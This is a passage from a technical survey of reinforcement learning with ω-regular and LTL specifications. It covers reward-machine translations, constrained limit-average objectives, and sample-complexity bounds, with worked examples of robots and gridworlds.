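The machine tracks only the automaton's current state and whether the agent has deviated, so it has one more state than the automaton. Le and colleagues conjecture that a machine of about this size is the smallest possible. The petrol example has one accepting simple component, in which the car waits after exactly one visit. The machine gives a reward of 0 before the visit, 1 per step while the car waits afterwards, and 0 after the car sets off for the station again.

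### The two inequalities

Let $J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)$ be the limit-average reward that the machine pays to a policy $\pi$. Le and colleagues derive the theorem from two facts:

$$\text{for every }\pi:\quad J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)\ \le\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi),$$

$$\text{for every }\pi\text{ there is a }\pi'\text{ with}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi)\ \le\ J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi').$$

The average reward of a single run is either 0 or 1, so $J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)$ is the probability that a run has average reward 1. Such a run eventually enters a covered state and follows the prescribed actions from then on. It may move between overlapping components on the list, but only to an earlier one, so it eventually stays in a single component. There it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability one and satisfies the specification. This gives the first inequality.

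For the second, let $\pi'$ copy $\pi$ until the run reaches a covered state and follow the prescribed actions from then on. Every run of $\pi'$ that reaches a covered state has an average reward of 1. With probability one, every run of $\pi$ that satisfies the specification reaches a covered state, because the state-action pairs it uses infinitely often form an accepting end component, which contains a simple one. The two policies behave identically until then, so the expected average reward of $\pi'$ is at least the probability that $\pi$ satisfies the specification.

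Now let $\pi^*$ maximise the reward. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\varphi)\ \le\ J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi')\ \le\ J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi^*)\ \le\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}(\varphi),$$

so no policy has a higher satisfaction probability than $\pi^*$.

The same argument applies to near-optimal policies. If a policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the middle inequality holds up to $\varepsilon$, and the policy's satisfaction probability is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This matters because a learning algorithm rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. However, a policy with the best satisfaction probability may not have a near-optimal reward. For example, a robot that alternates between dock and workshop satisfies "visit the workshop infinitely often" with certainty, but it receives no reward if the list prescribes staying at the workshop.

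### Recording transitions as the agent discovers them

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine can record them during the run. Its state consists of the automaton's current state, the set $E$ of product transitions seen so far, and a flag for whether the agent is still eligible for reward. For each possible set $E$, the designer works out in advance the components and prescribed actions that would be correct if $E$ were complete.

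The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in a state that $E$ covers, as long as the flag is up. The flag goes down if the agent deviates from the prescribed action and the resulting transition is already in $E$. A new transition is added to $E$ and raises the flag again. The agent needs this reset because the prescription was based on incomplete information, and a component that looked closed, for example, may have an exit. Since there are only finitely many transitions, the flag can be raised again only finitely often.

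In the petrol example, the machine initially gives a reward of 0 because it has recorded no components. When the car first waits after its single visit, the machine records that waiting leaves the car where it is. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 per step until the car drives to the station again.

Both inequalities still hold. A run with average reward 1 eventually stays in what looks like an accepting component. If one of the component's actions could lead elsewhere, that transition would eventually occur with probability one, because the run uses the action infinitely often. The apparent component is therefore a real one. For the other inequality, $\pi'$ copies $\pi$ until it enters a true accepting simple component and then follows that component's actions. It has never tried any other actions there, so the machine has recorded no competing component that shares a state with this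 one and ends up prescribing the same actions. The policy $\pi'$ depends on the true transitions, which the agent does not know, but the proof only requires that $\pi'$ exists.

The drawback is that the number of machine states is exponential in the size of the product. With two environment states, three automaton states and two actions, there are $2\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 2=24$ possible product transitions, since the automaton's next state is determined. That gives $2^{24}$ possible sets $E$, or about 17 million. An agent never has to store the whole machine, because it can keep a list of the transitions it has seen. But a learning algorithm that treats each machine state separately has to relearn its values every time it discovers a new transition.

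Such an algorithm must also handle a multichain problem, since the machine keeps every transition it has recorded and never returns to an earlier set $E$. Le and colleagues give a procedure that converges without any assumption on the MDP. In round $k$ it solves a discounted problem with $\gamma=1-1/k$ to accuracy $1/k$, with a failure probability of at most $1/k^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. If the solver returns deterministic stationary policies, of which there are finitely many, every policy from some round on is optimal for the average reward, although the agent cannot tell when it has reached that round.

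### Why separate translation fails

One way to handle a constraint $\psi$ with a threshold $q$ is to build one reward machine for the objective and another for the constraint. The agent then maximises the average reward from the objective's machine while keeping the average reward from the constraint's machine at or above $q$. By the first inequality, any policy that meets this requirement satisfies $\psi$ with probability at least $q$, but this approach can be far from optimal.

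The weak point is the second inequality, which provides a policy $\pi'$ that earns the full reward from one machine by following the actions that machine prescribes. The other machine may prescribe different actions in the same states, in which case a run that satisfies both specifications may earn nothing from either.

Wagner and colleagues show in the November 2025 version that this can happen with only two states. In the example of the robot with the dock and the workshop, suppose the objective is to visit the workshop infinitely often and the constraint is to visit the dock infinitely often with probability at least 0.9. Suppose also that the objective's machine lists "stay at the workshop" first, and the constraint's machine lists "stay at the dock" first. Each also lists "alternate", to cover the remaining state.

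| Behaviour from the dock | Objective satisfied | Constraint satisfied | Objective's machine pays | Constraint's machine pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Move to the workshop and stay | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate forever | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |

Alternating satisfies both specifications with certainty, but each machine stops giving reward as soon as the robot leaves the place where it should have stayed. In the translated problem, the optimal policy is therefore to commit to "stay at the dock" with probability 0.9 and to "move to the workshop and stay" with probability 0.1. This policy visits the workshop infinitely often with probability 0.1, although alternating does so with probability 1. If a second constraint also required infinitely many workshop visits with probability 0.9, the translated problem would have no feasible policy.

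Here the designer could repair the machines by listing "alternate" first in both. In other environments no component satisfies both specifications, so the agent has to divide its runs between components that each satisfy one. The machines then have to give reward in whichever component the agent chooses.

### The repair in the November 2025 version

Wagner and colleagues let the agent make that choice openly. Their translation in the November 2025 version changes both the MDP and the machines.

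First, the agent gets extra actions for announcing an end component. An announcement changes the machines' memory but does not affect the environment. The reward then depends on whether the agent stays in the component it has chosen, rather than in one the designer prescribed in advance.

The two machines also share one memory, so they always record the same past transitions and the same announced component. They differ only in when they give a reward. If the component satisfies only the objective, only the objective's machine gives a reward, and if it satisfies both specifications, both machines do. The robot can announce the component in which it alternates between dock and workshop, and it then earns 1 per step from each machine.

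Finally, discovering a new transition resets the agent's commitment, because the transition may lead out of the announced component or reveal a better one. The agent can announce again after each reset, and the number of resets is finite because there are finitely many transitions to discover.

By the theorem, constrained ω-regular problems have an optimality-preserving translation to constrained limit-average problems with reward machines. The translation is a sampling-based reduction in the sense of Alur and colleagues because the agent can simulate the announcing actions without knowing any transition probabilities.

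The November version does not include a proof, and a proof would need to handle one case carefully. At a junction between a left and a right room, an agent that has to keep visiting both rooms must use two different actions in the same state, so no simple end component is enough. But if the announced component permits both actions, an agent can stay inside it and always turn left. A reward for merely staying inside would then go to a run that never visits the right room. One solution is to add the bit from the August 2026 revision, so that the agent again needs only one action per state.

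The version also does not specify the size of the machines. If the shared memory records which transitions have been discovered, the number of possible memories is again exponential.

The paper also does not discuss near-optimal policies. They would carry over to the original problem if both inequalities held for the two machines together, so that for every policy $\pi$ a single policy $\pi'$ had an average reward from each machine at least as large as the probability that $\pi$ satisfies that machine's specification. A policy whose constraint reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the threshold and whose objective reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best would then satisfy the constraint with probability at least $q-\varepsilon$ and come within $\varepsilon$ of the best success probability.

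The most practical gap is that the version does not say how to solve the resulting constrained average-reward problem. That problem is usually multichain, so a stationary policy may not be enough. Solving a sequence of discounted problems, as Le and colleagues do for one specification, can fail under a constraint, as it does in the waiting example. A planner who knows the transition probabilities can use the linear program of Brázdil and colleagues, but could also solve the original problem directly.

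### The simpler route in the revision

In the August 2026 revision, Wagner and colleagues avoid most of this machinery by translating only after every target has become absorbing. Let $F$ be a set of absorbing states, and let the agent earn 1 for each step in $F$ and 0 elsewhere. Once a run has entered $F$ it never leaves, so the probability of being in $F$ at step $i$ can only rise with $i$, and it converges to the probability of ever reaching $F$. The average over steps has the same limit:

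$$J_{\mathrm{avg}}(\pi)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_i\in F)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{reach }F).$$

For an absorbing hazard $U$, a reward of 1 for each step outside $U$ and 0 for each step inside it has an expected long-run average equal to the probability of avoiding $U$ forever. Computing this reward requires no memory of earlier steps.

This equality holds for every policy, unlike a pair of inequalities that may involve different policies. The designer can therefore translate the objective and the constraint separately. The translation doesn't change either value for any policy, so it preserves which policies are feasible, optimal and near-optimal.

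General recurrence objectives require first constructing the collapsed MDP, in which deciding to stay in a component leads to one of four absorbing outcomes. The objective and the constraint each have a reward that is 1 in the outcomes that satisfy them. For the robot with the dock and the workshop, the collapsed MDP has a single component. Staying there leads to the outcome "both", where both rewards are 1, so the conflict between the machines does not arise. For the robot with the unreliable lift, the optimal policy has an average reward of 0.15 for the objective and 0.9 for the constraint, which are the probabilities of satisfying each.

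The designer needs the end components to build the collapsed MDP, and these depend on which transitions are possible. The translation therefore depends on $P$, although the definition of Alur and colleagues requires it to be independent, and the agent has to identify the components from samples before it can use the rewards. The translation also works only for recurrence, but it makes the problem smaller instead of exponentially larger.

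### Average rewards for a restricted class of specifications

Kazemi and colleagues restrict both the specification and the environment to obtain a translation that standard algorithms can use directly. Their agent learns in a single uninterrupted run, with no resets to the initial state.

The translation requires an absolute liveness specification. This means that at least one run satisfies the specification, and that adding any finite prefix to a satisfying run produces another satisfying run. "Eventually reach $t$", "visit $c$ infinitely often" and "from some moment on, stay at $c$" all qualify. "Never enter $u$" doesn't, because a run with a prefix that passes through $u$ violates it. The environment must also be communicating, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other.

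Under these two assumptions, the best achievable satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. If some policy satisfies the specification with positive probability, there is an accepting end component that the agent can reach with certainty from anywhere. The usual objection to giving a reward of 1 for every acceptance therefore does not apply, because the agent never has to give up a higher probability of success for more frequent acceptances.

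The product MDP may still not be communicating, because the automaton may be unable to return to an earlier state. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state and incurs a penalty. The resets do not compromise the specification, because everything before the last one is only a finite prefix.

The penalty for resetting has to be high enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Suppose the policies that reset infinitely often do so on at least a fraction $f$ of steps in the long run. The agent earns at most 1 per step from acceptances, so a penalty above $1/f$ gives all these policies a negative average reward, while a policy that stops resetting averages at least zero. If one of them resets only once in 200 steps, the penalty has to exceed 200. The fraction $f$ depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the translation is correct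 for a suitable penalty but does not specify its value.

The guarantee also covers only policies that are stationary and deterministic on the product. Without this restriction, an agent given the specification "from some moment on, stay at $a$" could stay for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, and so on. Its average reward would approach that of staying forever because the interruptions become increasingly rare, but the run would violate the specification. Such a policy needs unlimited memory, and the learning algorithm used in the experiments does not search for such policies.

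Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the earlier translations by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues, both combined with Q-learning. In the first test, no method could reset the environment. For each method and benchmark, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many benchmarks, the earlier methods failed with all 200 combinations. The new method succeeded with some combinations on every benchmark, although others failed.

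In a second test, the earlier methods could restart the environment regularly, and the authors tuned all settings by hand. All methods then found optimal policies, in the following times:

| Benchmark | Environment states | Product states | New method (no restarts) | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 s | 7.09 s | 12.56 s |
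| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

The new method was the fastest on three of the ten benchmarks and tied on one, but it was slower than both alternatives on the two largest. Its main advantage is therefore that it works without restarts, rather than that it learns faster. The reset cost was 1 on most benchmarks but 150 on *adverse*, so the right value can vary widely between environments.

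The assumptions exclude much of what makes problems with a risk threshold interesting. If the highest achievable probability of satisfying a specification is 0 or 1, a threshold on that specification alone is either impossible to meet or achievable with certainty. A communicating environment also has no traps, so it excludes the irreversible accidents that motivate many safety constraints.

Kazemi and colleagues give the specification strict priority over a second goal. Among the policies that satisfy the specification with the highest probability, the agent maximises a separate average reward. An exact optimum may need infinite memory. Suppose the agent has to visit one state infinitely often but receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in another. It can reach an average of 1 only by making its visits ever rarer. With a fixed gap between visits, it needs only finite memory and can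 come as close to 1 as desired by lengthening the gap.

Their reward machine achieves this with one extra bit. Most of the time the agent collects the separate reward, but at each step the bit has a small probability of changing. The agent then receives a penalty at every step until it produces an acceptance. In seven case studies with 2 to 28 environment states, the learned policies satisfied the specification with probability one. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum in six cases and within 0.1 in the seventh.

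## Learning when the transition probabilities are unknown

In the November 2025 version, Wagner and colleagues state that estimating the transition probabilities and then planning with the estimates works in the limit for all ω-regular specifications. In the August 2026 revision, they bound the number of samples the agent needs, but only for recurrence objectives and only given some knowledge of how rare the important transitions are.

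### Estimating and replanning forever

In the November algorithm, the agent explores so that it tries every action in every state infinitely often, for instance by acting at random and regularly restarting from the initial state. After $k$ observed transitions, it estimates the transition probabilities, then solves the linear program for the estimated product MDP to obtain a policy $\pi_k$. Exploration continues, so the estimates and the policy keep changing.

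The guarantee concerns two quantities, the constraint violation and the loss of success compared with an optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\max\{0,\ q-\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_k}(\psi)\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi^*}(\varphi)-\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_k}(\varphi).$$

Both tend to zero with probability one as $k$ grows. The November version mistakenly prints a minimum in the first formula, which the revision corrects to a maximum. With the minimum and $q=0.9$, a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability 0.7 would have a violation of $\min\{0,0.2\}=0$, and one that satisfies it with probability 0.95 would have a violation of −0.05.

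Convergence needs an argument because a tiny error in a transition probability can change a satisfaction probability from 1 to 0, though only if it makes a possible transition impossible or the reverse. The agent never observes an impossible transition, so its estimate never includes one. With probability one it eventually observes every possible transition, and from then on the estimated MDP has the same end components as the true one. The remaining errors affect only the coefficients of the linear program, and the value of each policy changes continuously with those coefficients. This argument relies on the revision's corrected flow equations.

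### When the estimate makes the constraint infeasible

The November version does not say what the agent does if no policy meets the threshold in the estimated model. Suppose every route carries a risk of 0.1 and the threshold is $q=0.9$, so that the true problem is feasible with no slack. Whenever the agent estimates the risk to be above 0.1, the estimated linear program has no solution, and the theorem's sequence of policies is not defined. This happens about half of the time, and with probability one it happens infinitely often as the agent collects more samples.

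The difficulty disappears with enough samples if some policy keeps the risk below the threshold by a margin. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the unavoidable risk is 0.09. After 10,000 samples, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.003, so an estimate above 0.1 would be more than three standard errors too high.

For constraints without a margin, the agent can plan with a slightly lower threshold and raise it towards $q$ as it learns. The reduction has to shrink more slowly than the estimation error. The revision does this indirectly, using a learning method from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) that lowers the threshold by $3\varepsilon/8$ for a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of samples of each state-action pair, then the reduction is 0.0375 at $N=10{,}000$.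 That is more than twelve times the standard error in the example, so the estimated problem is almost certainly feasible.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

The convergence theorem does not specify how large $k$ has to be, and no theorem can without further assumptions. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ the user chooses, it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of samples may depend only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

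A small recurrence problem from the revision shows the obstacle. The agent's objective is to visit marked states infinitely often. At a fork, it can gamble or enter a corridor. The gamble leads with probability 1/2 to a marked state where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. The corridor leads to another marked state and then to a waiting room. One action in the waiting room returns the agent to that marked state with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it in the waiting room.

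| Choice at the fork | Success if $p=0$ | Success if $p>0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 |

If $p$ is positive, however small, an agent that keeps trying to return will do so infinitely often with probability one. The best choice therefore depends on whether $p$ is exactly zero, and the wrong choice is worse by 0.5 in either case. Suppose $p=10^{-8}$ and an algorithm stops after sampling the return action a million times. With probability 0.99 the sample contains no return, so it is identical to what the algorithm would see if $p$ were zero. The algorithm then makes the same choice in both environments and is wrong in one of them. A larger sample could distinguish this $p$ from zero, but the same problem would remain for a much smaller $p$.

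*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adapts a simpler example from Alur and colleagues, in which the agent should stay in its initial state forever. One action always keeps it there, and the other makes it leave with probability $p$. Always choosing the first action succeeds with probability 1, while always choosing the second succeeds with probability 0. The agent cannot tell the two actions apart until it sees the second one fail. If $p=0.001$, it must try the second action about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing this.

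Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable only if its truth can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. "Reach the target within 20 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the target", "never enter the trap" and "visit the dock infinitely often" do not. Adding a constraint cannot make learning easier, because the unconstrained problem is the special case $q=0$.

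For discounted reward, the required number of samples does not depend on the probability of the rarest transition. An engineer could use a discounted version of LTL for this reason, but Perez and colleagues point out that its formulas mean something quite different from those of standard LTL.

### Two kinds of rare transition

The revision obtains finite bounds by letting them depend on two more quantities. The first, $p$, is the smallest positive probability of any internal transition, meaning a transition under an action that a maximal end component permits. In the corridor example, $p$ is the probability of returning from the waiting room.

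The transient time $B$ bounds the expected number of steps that any deterministic stationary policy takes, from any starting state, to settle into the states it visits forever. An agent that leaves a state with probability 0.02 at each step stays there for 50 steps on average, so an environment that allows such a policy has $B\ge 50$.

Each quantity guards against a different mistake about the end components. If the agent misses an internal transition, a true component may not be strongly connected in its model. In the corridor example, the agent would conclude that it can never return to the marked state. If the agent misses an exit, its model can contain a component that doesn't exist. For example, if a charging station sends a robot into the trap with probability 0.001 per step and the robot misses this transition, it would conclude that it can wait at the station safely forever.

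That robot takes 1,000 steps on average to fall into the trap, so $B$ is at least 1,000. In general, a group of states can look closed because the agent has not yet seen a way out. Wagner and colleagues prove that at least one action leaves such a group with probability at least $1/B$. If every exit were rarer, some policy would stay in the group for more than $B$ steps on average before settling elsewhere, contradicting the definition of $B$. An agent that samples each action $N$ times therefore misses such an exit with probability at most $(1-1/B)^N\le e^{-N/B}$. For the charging station, the agent needs about 4,600 samples to reduce the chance of missing the danger to 0.01.

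A bound in terms of $B$ and $p$ does not remove the problem of rare events, because knowing $B$ requires knowing something about those events. A designer who knows that $B$ is at most 50 already knows that waiting at the charging station cannot carry a hidden risk of one in a thousand per step. Such knowledge may be realistic for a simulator or a well-understood machine, but when the main worry is an unknown hazard, it is close to what the designer wanted to learn.

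### The revision's algorithm

The algorithm assumes a generative model, so the agent does not need to explore. It draws $N$ samples for each state-action pair and proceeds as follows:

1. It records which transitions have occurred at least once and runs the graph search for maximal end components on them.
2. It builds the collapsed MDP from these components.
3. It relabels the samples of the exits. A sample in which action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$ becomes a sample in which the exit $(s,a)$ led to the component containing $s'$.
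4. It passes these samples, and the rewards for the absorbing outcomes, to a learner for constrained long-run average reward.
5. It translates the resulting mixture policy back to the original MDP, as in the proof that a mixture of two policies is enough.

The samples of internal actions are needed only to identify the components. The collapsed MDP does not contain these actions, and choosing to stay in a component has a known outcome.

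The agent uses the same samples to find the components and to estimate the exit probabilities. The proof treats the relabelled samples as freshly drawn once the components are right, which is not strictly correct, because conditioning on correct identification changes their distribution. The result still holds, because samples relabelled according to the true components have the right distribution without conditioning, and they match the agent's samples whenever the agent has identified the components correctly. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the two stages.

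The learner in step 4 is the method of Wei and colleagues, which estimates a model from the samples and runs a primal-dual search on it instead of solving a linear program. It returns an equally weighted mixture of the policies from all rounds. The learner also adds a small random amount to each reward and rounds the Lagrange multiplier to a grid, so that the proof has to cover only finitely many reward functions.

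Therefore, only the November version uses a linear program for learning. The revision uses flow equations to prove which policies are sufficient, but its learner never solves them. Solving a linear program on the estimated collapsed MDP instead would produce a mixture of only two policies. But the sample bound for the primal-dual learner does not automatically cover this variant, because the bound's proof relies on the random perturbation and the grid.

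The search needs no new samples after the start, but it may need a lot of computation. For a given environment, the number of rounds that Wei and colleagues prescribe grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the rounds by 256.

### How many samples the agent needs

Wagner and colleagues call a policy ε-optimal if it satisfies the objective with a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the constrained optimum and the constraint with probability at least $q-\varepsilon$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and provided that some policy meets the threshold, their algorithm returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least

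$$1-S^2A\,e^{-Np}-c\,SA\,e^{-c'N\varepsilon^2/B},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants that do not depend on the environment. Up to logarithmic factors, the agent therefore needs about

$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state-action pair.

The term $1/p$ is the cost of seeing every internal transition at least once. There are at most $S^2A$ of them, and $N$ samples miss any given one with probability at most $(1-p)^N\le e^{-Np}$. With 100 states and 4 actions, $S^2A$ is 40,000. To push this part of the failure probability below 1%, the agent needs

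$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(40{,}000/0.01)}{p}\ \approx\ \frac{15.2}{p}.$$

| $p$ | Samples per pair | Samples for all 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 152 | 60,800 |
| 0.01 | 1,520 | 608,000 |
| 0.001 | 15,200 | 6,080,000 |

The size of the environment has little effect per pair because it enters only through a logarithm. With 200 states, the number 15.2 rises to 16.6. It falls to 11.3 if each action has at most two possible successors, because then only 800 transitions can be missed.

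The term $B/\varepsilon^2$ accounts for the samples needed to estimate the exit probabilities accurately. With $B=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ it is 20,000, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. It also covers the samples needed to find the exits, since 10.6 samples per unit of $B$, or 530 here, reduce the part of the failure probability due to missed exits to below 1%. In this example, the term $1/p$ would dominate only if some internal transition had a probability below about one in 20,000.

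The learner's own bound is $(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$, where the bias span $H$ measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward that an agent collects above or below its long-run average. For the rewards in the collapsed MDP, $H$ is at most that MDP's transient time, because an agent can fall behind its long-run average only until it settles. Collapsing adds at most one step to the transient time, for the decision to stay. Therefore, $B+H$ is of order $B$.

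Wei and colleagues describe their sample size as the number for each state-action pair, but the formula they print, $SA(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, makes sense as the total over all pairs. The example uses it as the total, which fits their lower bound, since they state that bound explicitly for the total. If the formula did apply to each pair, the accuracy term in the example would be 400 times as large.

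The failure probability applies to the learning process, whereas the risk threshold applies to runs of the learned policy. With $q=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a failure probability of 1%, successful learning returns a policy that satisfies the constraint in at least 85% of runs. In the remaining 1% of cases, there is no guarantee about the policy. Before learning begins, the probability that a future run will satisfy the constraint is therefore at least $0.99\times 0.85$, or about 0.84.

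### Why neither term can be avoided

The revision proves that every algorithm with a generative model needs on the order of $1/p+B/\varepsilon^2$ samples per state-action pair in the worst case. The proof combines two families of environments.

To show the dependence on $1/p$, the construction joins $n$ copies of the fork with the gamble and the corridor. Each waiting room has $m$ candidate actions. In about half of the copies, none of these actions leads back. In the others, one action, chosen at random, leads back with probability $p$. An algorithm that has not seen a return has to guess which way to go at the fork. To be within 1/8 of the optimum with probability at least 3/4, an algorithm needs at least $nm/(16p)$ samples in total, or $1/(16p)$ per candidate action.

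To derive $B/\varepsilon^2$, the revision adapts a construction by Zurek and Chen (2024). An agent chooses between a gamble that succeeds with probability $1/2$ and an action that eventually succeeds with probability either $1/2+\varepsilon$ or $1/2-\varepsilon$. The second action produces an outcome once in $B$ attempts on average and otherwise has no effect. Distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes, each requiring $B$ samples on average. With $B=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this means 400 outcomes and 20,000 samples.

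The paper's title calls the method near-optimal in this sense, which ignores constants and logarithms that can be large. With 100 forks, 4 candidate actions, $p=0.001$ and a failure probability of 1/4, the lower bound is about 62 samples per candidate action, and the corresponding term of the upper bound is about 14,400.

Neither family includes a constraint. Since the upper bound for constrained problems has the same form, adding a constraint makes learning harder by at most constant and logarithmic factors, if the designer tolerates a violation of up to $\varepsilon$.

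### Unknown $p$ and $B$

The algorithm does not need $p$ as an input, but the learner needs a value for $B$. If the designer has none, the revision runs the algorithm repeatedly with growing sample sizes and increasingly ambitious settings. For $N$ samples per pair, it sets

$$B_N=N^{1/4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon_N=N^{-1/4}.$$

Once $N$ is large enough, $B_N$ exceeds the true transient time, whatever its value. The exponent in the accuracy term, $N\varepsilon_N^2/B_N$, then equals $N^{1/4}$, so the failure probabilities of successive runs have a finite sum. Therefore, with probability one, only finitely many runs fail, and both the constraint violation and the loss of success tend to zero.

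Like the November version's guarantee, this one holds only in the limit, and there is no signal that the agent has learned enough. If the true transient time is 50, the setting for $B$ is too small until $N$ reaches $50^4$, or 6.25 million samples per pair. The settings were chosen to simplify the proof, and a designer with even a rough upper bound on $B$ would do much better to use it.

### Learning without a generative model

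Perez and colleagues do not use a generative model. Their agent can only sample runs from the initial state, with restarts. It maximises the probability of satisfying a single ω-regular specification, and the problem has no constraints.

To explore, the algorithm optimistically assumes that every action the agent has tried fewer than $k$ times leads to certain success, and computes the best policy under this assumption. The agent follows the policy for $T$ steps, updates its counts and starts again. If the policy leads to an action tried fewer than $k$ times, the agent learns more about that action. Otherwise the policy depends only on actions that the agent knows well, and the algorithm returns the policy.

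The length $T$ is the ε-recurrence time, which replaces $p$ and $B$. Under every deterministic stationary policy, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of $T$ steps has to visit every state of some set that it can never leave at least twice. A finite run of this length then usually shows what the agent would do forever. With $k$ of order $S^2T^2/\varepsilon^2$, the returned policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the optimum with high probability. Up to logarithmic factors, the agent follows a policy worse than $9\varepsilon$ from the optimum for at most

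$$\frac{S^3A\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

steps.

In a gridworld with 12 product states, 4 actions and $T=19$, an agent has to visit two cells repeatedly without falling into a trap. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem gives a $k$ of about 71 million. The run took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy. They conclude that $k$ may be larger than necessary. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, much smaller values usually sufficed.

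Voloshin and colleagues (2022) use a generative model and assume a known lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, including those outside end components. Their agent maximises discounted reward only among the policies most likely to satisfy an LTL formula, so a designer cannot accept a small extra risk of violating it in return for more reward.

For ordinary rewards, Zurek and Chen found the near-optimal sample size for long-run average reward without constraints, and Wei and colleagues extended the result to problems with constraints. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) had earlier studied discounted reward with constraints.

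| Work | Problem | Access | Order of samples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues, revision | Recurrence with a constraint | Generative model | $SA\,(1/p+B/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Perez and colleagues | One ω-regular specification | Runs with restarts | $S^3AT^3/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Zurek and Chen | Average reward | Generative model | $SA\,(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Wei and colleagues | Average reward with a constraint | Generative model | $SA\,(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ |
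| Vaswani and colleagues | Discounted reward with a constraint | Generative model | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ |

The last column's entry for Perez and colleagues counts steps under a clearly suboptimal policy, so it is not directly comparable with the others. For discounted reward, total values can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\varepsilon$ is measured relative to this maximum, the bound becomes $SA/\big((1-\gamma)\varepsilon^2\big)$, and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the transient time. Only the revision's bound contains $1/p$, because average rewards with known absorbing targets do not require the agent to learn where it can return forever.

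### Meeting the threshold exactly

The revision's guarantee allows the constraint probability to fall to $q-\varepsilon$, which Wei and colleagues call relaxed feasibility. Under strict feasibility, the returned policy must meet the threshold $q$, but its success probability may still be $\varepsilon$ below the optimum.

The cost of strictness depends on the Slater constant $\zeta$, which is the highest achievable probability of satisfying the constraint minus the threshold. If the agent can stay safe with probability 0.95 at best and the threshold is 0.9, then $\zeta=0.05$. Up to logarithmic factors, Wei and colleagues give a total of

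$$\frac{SA(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

samples for strict feasibility, and a lower bound of the same order. Compared with relaxed feasibility, a Slater constant of 0.05 increases the number by a factor of 400, and one of 0.01 by a factor of 10,000.

The factor $1/\zeta^2$ arises because the agent has to plan with a threshold slightly above $q$, so that estimation errors do not take its policy below $q$. Raising the threshold by a margin $\Delta$ lowers the probability of success by at most $\Delta/\zeta$, because a mixture that follows the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of runs and the optimal policy in the rest meets the higher threshold. This loss stays within $\varepsilon$ if the margin is at most $\varepsilon\zeta$, so the agent has to estimate the constraint to about that accuracy. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon\zeta$ in the relaxed bound gives the strict one.

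A designer who knows a lower bound on $\zeta$ can use the same reasoning to make the revision's algorithm strict. The agent runs it with accuracy $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\zeta/2$ and threshold $q+\varepsilon'$. The returned policy satisfies the constraint with probability at least $q$, and its success is within $\varepsilon'+\varepsilon'/\zeta\le\varepsilon$ of the optimum. With $B=50$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=0.05$, the accuracy term grows from 20,000 to 32 million samples per pair.

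This route also avoids a flaw in the 2025 preprint. In the strict case, the preprint defines the discount factor in terms of the permitted optimisation error, and that error in terms of the discount factor. Together, these settings require $\varepsilon\zeta=800(B+H)$, which is impossible for any realistic environment. The scaling does not depend on them because it follows from the relaxed bound.

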